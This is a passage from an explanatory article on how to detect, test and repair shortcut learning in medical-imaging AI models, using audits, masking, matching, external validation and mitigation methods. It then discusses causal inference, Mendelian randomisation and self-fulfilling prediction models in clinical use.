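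A model that flagged every portable film and no others would catch 240 of the 310 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 77%, and correctly clear 630 of the 690 patients without pneumonia, a specificity of 91%. Its AUC would be 0.84. These figures are respectable, but the model would ignore the lungs and miss all 70 patients with pneumonia who were well enough to reach the fixed machine.

Several tests can expose a model like this. The table lists them in roughly the order in which a team could run them.

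| Test | What it needs | Result that counts against the association | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Data only | An attribute predicts the label and is visible in the images | Attributes that nobody recorded |
| Masking | Model outputs on edited images | The model still works with the relevant region hidden | Shortcuts inside that region |
| Stratifying or matching | Model outputs, diagnoses and patient records | AUC falls towards 0.5 among similar patients | Unrecorded confounders |
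| Shortcut testing | Model weights and training data | Gaps between groups shrink as the model encodes an attribute less | Attributes that nobody thought to vary |
| Outcomes that should be unpredictable | Data only | A network predicts something that anatomy can't reveal | Whether the diagnostic model uses the same clues |
| External validation | Model outputs at other hospitals | AUC falls sharply | Shortcuts that the hospitals share |

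Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

### Auditing the data

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it in the input. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measures both conditions before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call them utility and detectability:

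utility = I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

detectability = I(A; Â)

Here A is an attribute such as the type of machine, Y is the label, and Â is a separate network's prediction of A from the image alone. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At the hospital in the example, 31% of films show pneumonia, which gives an entropy of 0.89 bits. Entropy is 0.72 bits among portable films and 0.47 among fixed ones, and averages 0.54 across all films. Knowing the machine therefore removes 0.35 bits, about 39% of the uncertainty. Drenkow and colleagues also correct utility for chance and scale it so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

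When the disease affects the image, a detectability test can overstate the traces left by the machine itself, because a network could guess the machine by recognising pneumonia. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one network on images with the disease and another on images without it.

They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign, leaving out images with missing attributes.

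| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions, but the networks could still recognise the original size.

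In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a mark with a utility of only 0.05 would match the diagnosis in about 63% of images. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with a similar utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark indicated the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and real associations seldom reverse completely.

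The method also works on text and tables. The most detectable attributes in 34,386 intensive care records included a missing temperature reading, which the dataset stored as a negative number. Ventilator use and treatment with dopamine, which raises blood pressure, were also highly detectable. Both indicate that staff had already recognised a serious illness, but also how ill the patient was. Drenkow and colleagues accept that a genuine sign of disease can score high on both measures, so an expert has to judge each attribute that the audit flags.

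The score of zero for skin colour means that skin colour and malignancy were unrelated in these images, but a classifier may still work less well on some skin colours. An attribute that barely varies in the training data has no utility there, yet it can affect a model's predictions, as background skin colour did in the dermatology audit.

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the researchers hope developers, healthcare organisations and regulators will use the method. A hospital that buys a finished model would need the developer's training data to audit it. The hospital could still usefully audit its own test data, because a shortcut that also works there inflates the model's score.

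### Hiding the region that should matter

The simplest experiment on a trained model is to hide the part of the image it should need. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of truth* (2024) with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. A network trained on whole images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers hid the lungs and 0.47 when they hid everything else.

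This result is weaker evidence of an artefact than it seems, because the fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, and a mask that follows the lung's outline may leave some of the fluid visible. When the researchers showed the network a rectangle around the lungs instead, the AUC was 0.91.

Sourget and colleagues also hid the whole rectangle and trained new networks on what remained, mainly the outer edges of the X-ray. These networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the networks must have used other clues. The result is strong evidence that the dataset contains such clues, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, because that network had the lungs available and may have used those.

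The same experiment on 1,345 retinal photographs gave a more reassuring result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, and networks trained and tested on photographs with the disc masked scored close to chance, at 0.58 with a close-fitting mask and 0.44 with a rectangular one. Networks given only the disc scored 0.78.

Masks can also create shortcuts. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area in only one group of patients, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. A mask that fits sick and healthy patients differently can reveal the diagnosis, so a rectangle of the same size for everyone is safer.

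In the portable X-ray example, hiding the lungs would show that the model doesn't depend on them, because its AUC would stay at 0.84. Showing only the lungs would be misleading, because a portable machine can affect the grain and contrast of the whole film. The model could still recognise the machine, and its good score would look like evidence that it reads the lungs.

### Testing within groups

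A clinician can check whether a model relies on the machine by calculating its AUC separately for portable and fixed films, without editing any images or inspecting the model's internals. The model in the example gives every portable film the same score, so it can't rank the 240 patients with pneumonia in that group above the 60 without it. It also gives every fixed film the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 for both types of film.

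The overall AUC hides this because most of the pairs of patients it compares mix portable and fixed films. The 310 patients with pneumonia and 690 without it form 213,900 pairs. In 71% of them, the sick patient has a portable film and the healthy one a fixed film, so the model ranks the pair correctly from the machine alone. In 27%, both films come from the same type of machine, and the model ranks the pair no better than chance. In the remaining 2%, the healthy patient has the portable film and the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The AUC is the first share plus half of the second, which gives 0.84.

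To run the check on local patients, a clinician could take these steps:

1. Collect consecutive patients, so that nobody chooses the cases, and record the model's score, the type of machine and the final diagnosis. Whoever makes the diagnosis should not have seen the score.
2. Separate the portable films from the fixed ones.
3. Calculate the AUC within each group, which ordinary statistical software does in one step.
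4. Compare the two results with the overall AUC.

The groups have to be large enough. With 70 sick and 630 healthy patients, chance can move the AUC of a useless model about 0.07 in either direction. With 10 sick and 90 healthy patients, the AUC can move by 0.19, so a small clinic couldn't distinguish a useless model from a fairly good one.

A real model would probably use both the machine and the lungs, so its AUC might fall from 0.84 to, say, 0.70 instead of 0.5. The 0.70 is more useful to a doctor, who already knows which patients are confined to bed.

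The largest recent application of this test comes from cancer pathology. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports that researchers used more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer to examine models that predict a tumour's mutations and other molecular traits from microscope images. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with microsatellite instability. BRAF mutations often occur alongside this instability, so a model can score well at predicting them by recognising the instability.

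The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade alone. For some tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, while grade was about 75% accurate. Pathologists already assign a grade when they look at the slide, so most of the models' apparent skill was available without using the models. Any hospital can make this kind of comparison, and it is useful even when nobody suspects a shortcut.

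### Matching patients on many variables

Splitting patients into groups becomes impractical with several confounders. Five variables with two values each produce 32 groups, many of which would be nearly empty. Matching avoids this by pairing each sick patient with the most similar healthy one.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a hip fracture model in this way. They had 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.78. They then matched each of the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with one that didn't, and repeated the matching with a longer list of variables each time.

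| Variables used to match the patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order | 0.52 |

The model would have passed the test if the researchers had accounted only for age and sex. When they accounted for the full list of variables, it did no better than chance. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

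The matching is convincing, but this model was likely to fail the test. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, and reduced the network's description of it to ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A classifier with so little information was unlikely to detect a fracture.

The researchers repeated the test on a hip fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. The model first located the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The researchers had fewer variables to match on, so an unrecorded confounder might have helped the model. But that confounder would have to be extraordinarily strong, given that all the recorded hospital variables at Mount Sinai together reached an AUC of only 0.89.

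Hidden confounders also cause errors when a doctor combines a model's score with other information. If the model has partly inferred the patient's age from the image, a doctor who adjusts for age counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient's data as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

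### Shortcut testing

Matching shows that performance depends on a group of variables, but not what would happen if the model had less access to one of them. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that changes this access directly.

They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, they multiplied the corrections from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the network's internal features carry more information about age, and a negative one removed some of it. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125. For each network, they measured how accurately a new output could predict age from the internal features, and how much the error rates for detecting fluid differed between younger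 and older patients.

If a network uses age as a shortcut, that difference should shrink as the features carry less information about age. The researchers tested this on the original data and on two altered versions.

| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and the gap in error rates |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Patients with fluid about 11 years older on average | −0.67 |
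| Patients with and without fluid of similar age | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means the networks that were worse at predicting age were also fairer. The test found a weak shortcut in the original data and a strong one in the data where the researchers had planted it.

The experiment also measured the difference between containing information about age and using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that could all predict age to within about nine years. Those trained on the balanced data had an average performance gap of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the biased data.

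In a second application, the networks detected an enlarged heart, and the attribute was race. The networks that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps between Black and White patients. Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the ordinary network and at least as accurate, so a developer could have chosen one of those.

The result for acne is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and a skin classifier was much worse at detecting acne in older people. Changing how strongly the classifier encoded age had no significant effect on this gap (a correlation of −0.18, *p* = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't appear to come from shortcut learning. But that correlation is close to the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so it is safer to conclude that the test didn't settle whether a shortcut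 causes the acne gap.

Shortcut testing requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model many times, which in practice limits it to developers. It also evaluates a way of training models, not the specific model a hospital has bought. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) collects several less demanding tests into a toolkit for teams that want to examine an existing model's internal vectors.

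### Outcomes that should be unpredictable

A team that has found a surprising association can train the same kind of network, on the same images, to predict something that can't be determined from the body. The knee X-ray study did this with patients' consumption of beans and beer. Hospital routines are a more practical choice. Badgeley and colleagues' networks predicted all 14 of the hospital variables they tried with better than chance accuracy, including which radiologist interpreted the film and how long the interpretation took. Both are usually determined after the X-ray is taken. A hip can't contain that information, so the films must contain traces of how the department worked.

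The AUC for a meaningless outcome shows roughly how well a network can predict without using any biology. If a network predicts the day of the week with an AUC of 0.65, then an AUC of 0.65 for a supposed new sign of dementia is weak evidence of a new sign. The comparison is fair only if the meaningless outcome is linked to age, sex and hospital about as strongly as the disease is. Otherwise, the network could fail to predict it just because it is unrelated to the confounders that matter.

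### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

External validation tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Early in the pandemic, many research teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such networks and tested them on patients from other hospitals, as described in DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

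Several of the published networks were trained on images of infected patients from journal articles and websites, and images of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. Any feature that identified an image's source therefore also identified its label. A network trained on data of this kind had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections, but only 0.76 on Spanish X-rays. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays had an AUC of 0.995 on images from its own dataset, but only 0.70 on the other collections. The first network lost about half of its performance above chance, and the second lost about 60%.

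A model's performance can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than a learned artefact, and the researchers tested some of them. Simpler networks, which should be less prone to memorising quirks, did no better. The collections might also have defined the disease differently. Images in journal articles tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the performance gap remained.

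The researchers also looked for the shortcuts directly. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the film. When the researchers swapped these letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient and fell by 5.63 for the infected one. Because pasting anything into an X-ray can disturb a network, they also made 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. They then confirmed the effect of the letters on a random sample of X-rays.

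Definitions can also differ in cancer pathology. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites mutation classifiers that did worse on patients from another hospital, and notes that laboratories establish microsatellite instability with several tests, which sometimes disagree. A hospital that finds a lower AUC than the developer reported should check how each of them established the diagnosis before attributing the drop to a shortcut.

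### Why passing proves less than failing

If a model's AUC falls to 0.5 among matched patients, and the groups are large enough, the model predicts nothing beyond what the matching variables already predict. If the AUC stays high, the test rules out only those variables as the explanation. A hospital that matches patients on age, sex and scanner might not know that one technician, who mostly worked on the intensive care ward, positioned patients differently, and the model could be using that difference.

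External validation can reveal some unrecorded confounders, such as a technician's habits, because they won't recur at another hospital. But it can't reveal habits that hospitals share. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest tubes could have an excellent AUC in every country, because doctors everywhere use the tubes to treat collapsed lungs.

The COVID-19 detectors probably benefited from patterns shared by both collections too. In both, more of the infected patients were men. Networks trained to recognise sex did so almost as well on the other collection's X-rays, so a COVID-19 detector could have used sex as a clue in both. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts like this. DeGrave judges that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

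A good external test includes patients for whom the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as people with a collapsed lung and no chest tube. Even a few dozen of these patients can be more informative than thousands of typical ones, because their results aren't hidden in an average.

### When adjustment removes a true sign

Tests that compare similar patients can also make a real sign of disease look like an artefact. Suppose a mutation makes tumours grow in a disorderly way, which pathologists record as a high grade. Of 100 tumours with the mutation, 80 are high-grade, compared with 20 of 100 without it. A model that recognises only the grade predicts the mutation with an AUC of 0.80, but its AUC among tumours of the same grade is 0.5.

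The pattern matches the one for portable X-rays, but the explanation differs. In this example, the mutation produces the disorder that the model recognises, so the association is a marker and not an artefact. If high-grade tumours had the mutation more often for some unrelated reason, the grade would be a proxy, and the figures would be the same. The Warwick results within high-grade tumours therefore don't show by themselves that the models had missed the biology. They do suggest that the models offer little beyond the grade, which matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy one.

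Adjusting for variables that the disease can't affect, such as age or scanner brand, is usually safe. Adjusting for something that the disease changes can remove part of the disease's effect. Film type is a borderline case, because severe pneumonia can confine a patient to bed and so affect which type of film is taken. Comparing patients within each film type is still sensible, since staff already know who is bedridden and want a prediction based on the lungs.

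In the hip fracture study, pain is also a consequence of the disease. Matching on pain does little harm there, because a visible break should still distinguish a fractured hip from a painful hip that isn't broken.

Adjusting for a variable can also create associations, as selection did in the biopsy example. Drenkow and colleagues describe a similar case, in which trauma and disease both raise the risk of death and so become linked among patients who died. For this reason, G-AUDIT doesn't train separate networks for each label when the input causes the label.

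### Whether repairs work

Developers who find a shortcut can change the data, the training or the finished model's scores. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared several methods on chest X-rays. The patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs for 95% of the training images, and the hardest test reversed this link.

| Method | AUC, original test images | AUC, link reversed |
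|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Separating features for disease and sex | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and separating features | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing repeats images of the rare combinations until sex no longer predicts the label. Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can detect sex from its internal features. The separation method in the table divides those features into two sets and penalises any statistical dependence between them, measured by distance correlation. A version that uses mutual information instead reached 0.85 without rebalancing.

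The simplest method was therefore nearly as good as the best one on these X-rays. The extra step helped more with retinal scans to which the researchers had added an artificial disturbance. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 after rebalancing, and 0.98 after rebalancing with the extra step.

Rebalancing requires retraining and can't repair a model that a hospital has already bought. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct the scores instead. Their idea is that a network learns how common the disease is in each group and builds this into its predictions. The correction removes that part:

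corrected odds = model's odds ÷ odds of disease in the patient's group

In the portable X-ray example, a well-calibrated model that recognises only the machine gives portable films a score of 0.8, or odds of 4, which are also the odds of disease in that group. Dividing the model's odds by the group's odds gives 1, or a score of 0.5. Fixed films, with a score of 0.1, also end up at 0.5. The correction removes everything the model learned, because it learned only to recognise the machine. Suppose the model also responds to haze in the lungs, and gives a patient with a hazy fixed film 0.3 and a patient with a clear portable film 0.6. After the correction, their scores are 0.79 and 0.27, so the patient with hazy lungs now ranks higher.

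Kina and Petersen tried this on a network that detected collapsed lungs and relied on chest tubes. They used a more flexible version of the correction, fitted separately for patients with and without a tube. Among patients for whom relying on the tube led to the wrong answer, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. Among those for whom it led to the right answer, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Most of the original 0.995 came from relying on the tube, so the fall isn't a real loss. The network had evidently also learned something about collapsed lungs, but its reliance on the tube had masked this.

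The test set had only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain. Users of the model must also know whether each patient has a tube, which is easy to check at the bedside but harder in an automated system.

All these repairs only work if someone has identified the shortcut and recorded it for each patient. Removing a suspected clue from the images is no substitute. When DeGrave and colleagues cropped the COVID-19 X-rays to their central 75% to remove the letters at the edges, performance at other hospitals didn't improve, probably because the networks relied on other clues instead.

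Collecting better data helped even though the researchers had no complete list of the shortcuts. They trained a network on infected and uninfected patients from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. The new dataset had only about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish one, but the AUC on the outside collection rose from 0.70 to 0.80. Saliency maps showed that the network relied more on the lungs, though not exclusively.

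## From a reliable association to a cause

An association that persists after matching and at new hospitals is unlikely to be a quirk of one scanner or department, but it still may not be causal. For example, a model that predicts sudden death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, might give higher scores when one wave has a slurred shape. Someone who says the slurring matters could be making any of three causal claims.

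| Causal claim | In the ECG example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature changes the model's output | Slurring the wave raises the score | Edited recordings, run through the model |
| The disease changes the feature | Scarred heart muscle slurs the wave | Laboratory experiments, genetic evidence or careful adjustment |
| Changing the feature changes the patient's outcome | Removing whatever slurs the wave prevents deaths | A randomised trial or, failing that, genetic evidence or careful adjustment |

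Statisticians write do(x) to mean that somebody sets the value of x rather than only observing it. In this notation, the claims concern P(score | do(feature)), P(feature | do(disease)) and P(outcome | do(feature)). Training teaches the model only P(outcome | feature), the probability of the outcome among patients who have the feature, for whatever reason they have it.

Explanation techniques address only the claim about the model's output, because they examine the model and not the patient. For example, using a computer to slur a wave in an ECG recording changes the model's score without changing anything in the patient's heart.

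Each claim can be true without the others. For example, eyeliner changed a model's haemoglobin prediction, but anaemia doesn't make people wear eyeliner, and removing it doesn't treat anaemia.

### The model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

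The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear safe to send home. The team instead chose logistic regression, in which the weight for asthma was visible and easy to change.

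Caruana and colleagues then reanalysed 14,199 of the project's patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves again showed lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

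The curves show exactly how the model uses each feature, but the intensive care explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or raising it above zero. Either choice is a medical judgement, because the curves don't show the correct value.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under current care, whereas a hospital that uses the score to choose treatment changes that care.

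### Adjusting with a causal diagram

An invented example shows what could have followed from acting on the score. A hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma.

| Severity | Treated at home | Died | Intensive care | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 700 | 21 (3%) |
| Severe | 10 | 4 (40%) | 190 | 38 (20%) |

In total, 73 of them died, or 7.3%, below the average of about 11% in Caruana and colleagues' data. A model given only the asthma diagnosis would rate them all as low-risk, and the hospital would send such patients home. To judge that policy, the hospital needs to know how many would die if it treated them all at home.

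Of the 110 patients already treated at home, 14 died, or 12.7%. That figure is too low, because doctors sent home few of the severe cases. A causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, makes the problem clear. Severity has arrows to both the place of care and death, so it is a confounder. Adjusting for it means taking the death rate at home for each level of severity and weighting it by how common that level is:

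P(death | do(home)) = Σₛ P(death | home, s) P(s) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.16

Sending all 1,000 patients home would therefore lead to about 160 deaths instead of 73.

The answer depends on the diagram being right. If doctors also kept frail patients in hospital, and nobody recorded frailty, the true figure would be higher than 16%. The hospital must also avoid adjusting for anything the care changes, such as the patient's oxygen level on the third day.

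Adjustment also requires that some patients of every kind received each treatment. The 40% here is estimated from ten people, and if doctors had sent every severe case to intensive care, the hospital would have no data to estimate it from. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better training data.

### Genetic variants as natural experiments

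Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene, more or less at random. If a variant raises the level of some trait, chance has in effect assigned its carriers to a higher level since conception, before diet, illness or hospitals could interfere. Mendelian randomisation uses such variants to test whether the trait causes a disease. For a single variant, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of trait on disease = effect of variant on disease ÷ effect of variant on trait

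Suppose carriers of a variant have 0.2 standard deviations more fat in their bone marrow, and their log-odds of a fracture are 0.06 higher. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of marrow fat on the log-odds of a fracture is then 0.06 ÷ 0.2 = 0.3.

This calculation assumes that the variant affects the trait, is not linked to confounders such as ancestry, and affects the disease only through the trait. The last assumption fails when a variant influences the disease by several routes, which geneticists call pleiotropy. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* names pleiotropy and weak variants as the main limits on using this method with imaging traits.

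The method can contradict observational studies. According to *UK Biobank*, an article about the British research database of that name, the method supported a protective effect of a Mediterranean diet against dementia but not the suspected effect of sleep on Alzheimer's disease.

Researchers now apply it to traits that AI models measure. *Clinical implications of bone marrow adiposity* used deep learning to outline bones on MRI scans, measured marrow fat at four sites, and tested whether it affects osteoporosis, fractures and type 2 diabetes. In *AI‐derived endophenotypes are causally associated with Alzheimer's disease*, Wen, Toga and Davatzikos (2025) tested three measures of how old a brain looks and nine AI-derived patterns of brain structure.

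Marrow fat has a clear physical meaning, so a causal result would suggest something to treat. A brain pattern associated with Alzheimer's is harder to interpret because it may be early damage from the disease. In that case, a genetic variant that causes Alzheimer's would also produce the pattern, which could then look like the cause. Researchers can check for this by reversing the analysis and testing whether variants known to raise the risk of Alzheimer's change the pattern.

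Traits learned by a network, without a human definition, are a harder case. Julian, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, trained networks to compress each retinal photograph or OCT scan into 256 numbers. Many of these numbers were associated with heart disease, stroke or dementia. But only 23 of the photograph numbers and 7 of the OCT numbers were detectably influenced by the combined effect of many genetic variants, so most would be poor candidates for Mendelian randomisation.

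Several of the strongest variants lay in genes for pigmentation, such as *TYR* and *OCA2*. Pigment changes how bright a retina looks in a photograph, and it also varies with ancestry. If such a variant were used as a proxy for a retinal number that predicts heart disease, the analysis might instead test whether pigment causes heart disease. Julian and colleagues present their biological explanations as hypotheses for further work. *A review of self-supervised imaging phenotypes for genome-wide association studies* (Patel, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that traits learned this way can also encode scanner effects and demographic differences.

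An AI measurement can even partly reflect something other than the organ it is named after. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* estimated the size and function of the heart's left upper chamber from ECGs and found 12 regions of the genome linked to the estimates. The estimates' genetic correlation with MRI measurements of the same chamber was only 0.34 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that genes influenced both in the same way. The variant most strongly linked to the estimates was already known to affect several other ECG measurements. A variant that changes the AI's estimate therefore may not be a good stand-in for a change in the chamber itself.

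### From an ECG to scarred heart muscle

The ECG example at the start of this section is based on a June 2026 study in *Nature*, in which Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues presented a model that predicts sudden cardiac death. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, they used more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 patients in Sweden, linked to death certificates.

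The model flagged 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and 7% of that group died suddenly each year. Doctors currently decide who needs a defibrillator, an implant that stops lethal heart rhythms, mainly by measuring with ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Among patients flagged by that test, the annual rate of sudden death was 4.6%. More than 86% of the patients the model flagged had not been flagged by ultrasound. The model's signal also held in data from the United States and Taiwan.

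To find out what the model was using, the researchers trained a generative model to gradually turn a low-risk patient's ECG into a high-risk one. Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a subtle slurring in aVL, one of the standard views of the heart's electrical activity, was new to the medical literature. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the slurring occurs at the end of the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat.

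This is good evidence about the model, although a gradual change that alters several features at once can't show how much the slurring contributes by itself. The evidence about the disease is weaker. The slurring suggests that the electrical signal breaks up as it crosses the heart muscle, and MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread scarring that could have this effect. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and the team has not yet confirmed it with biopsies. Doctors also tend to order heart MRIs for patients they already suspect have a problem.

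A biopsy could confirm the scarring, but not that it causes the slurred wave. To test that, researchers could scar living heart tissue in a laboratory and measure whether the signal breaks up, then reduce the scarring and see whether the signal recovers. This would show that scarring causes the slurring only if the tissue behaves like a whole heart and the treatment changes nothing else that affects the signal.

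Whether the model should guide treatment is a separate question, because a defibrillator stops lethal rhythms without removing any scars. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that flagged patients who had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to die than the model predicted. This result is encouraging, but doctors chose who received the implants and may have favoured patients who were otherwise healthy enough to benefit. In the next phase of the study, clinicians will offer flagged patients a patch that continuously monitors the heart.

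The evidence is less specific for another ECG model, which predicts future type 2 diabetes. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* linked the model's score to several waveform changes, fat around the heart, blood pressure and existing blood sugar levels. Genetic variation explained 10.5% of the variation in the score. These findings make a biological explanation plausible, but don't show whether early diabetes alters the heart or whether something else, such as excess weight, affects both.

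### Predictions that appear to confirm themselves

An accurate prediction can still harm patients when doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients unnecessary side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model has learned that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

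Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months, yet the AUC rises. The model had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and withholding treatment from them made the prediction more accurate. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

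A falling AUC can likewise be good news. If doctors give effective treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of them have one, and the predictions look worse. The meaning of a change therefore depends on whom the hospital treats and what it did before, as van Amsterdam and colleagues work out for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature:

| The model directs treatment to | Previous policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
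|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the old policy treated everyone alike. By its logic, sending asthma patients home would probably have lowered the pneumonia model's AUC. Monitoring might therefore have revealed that mistake, but it would not have revealed the one in the radiotherapy example.

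Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match actual rates, doesn't solve the problem. For each group of patients, the change in the outcome rate is:

change in outcome = change in treatment × effect of treatment

If a model was well calibrated before doctors began using it and remains so afterwards, this product must be zero in the simple case. Either the model didn't change anyone's treatment, or it changed treatment only where the change made no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated once doctors use it.

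This matters particularly for hidden associations, because a model may have learned that a group does badly only because doctors used to treat it badly. If the model's prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment as futile, the group will continue to do badly, which makes the prediction appear accurate.

### What a trial randomises

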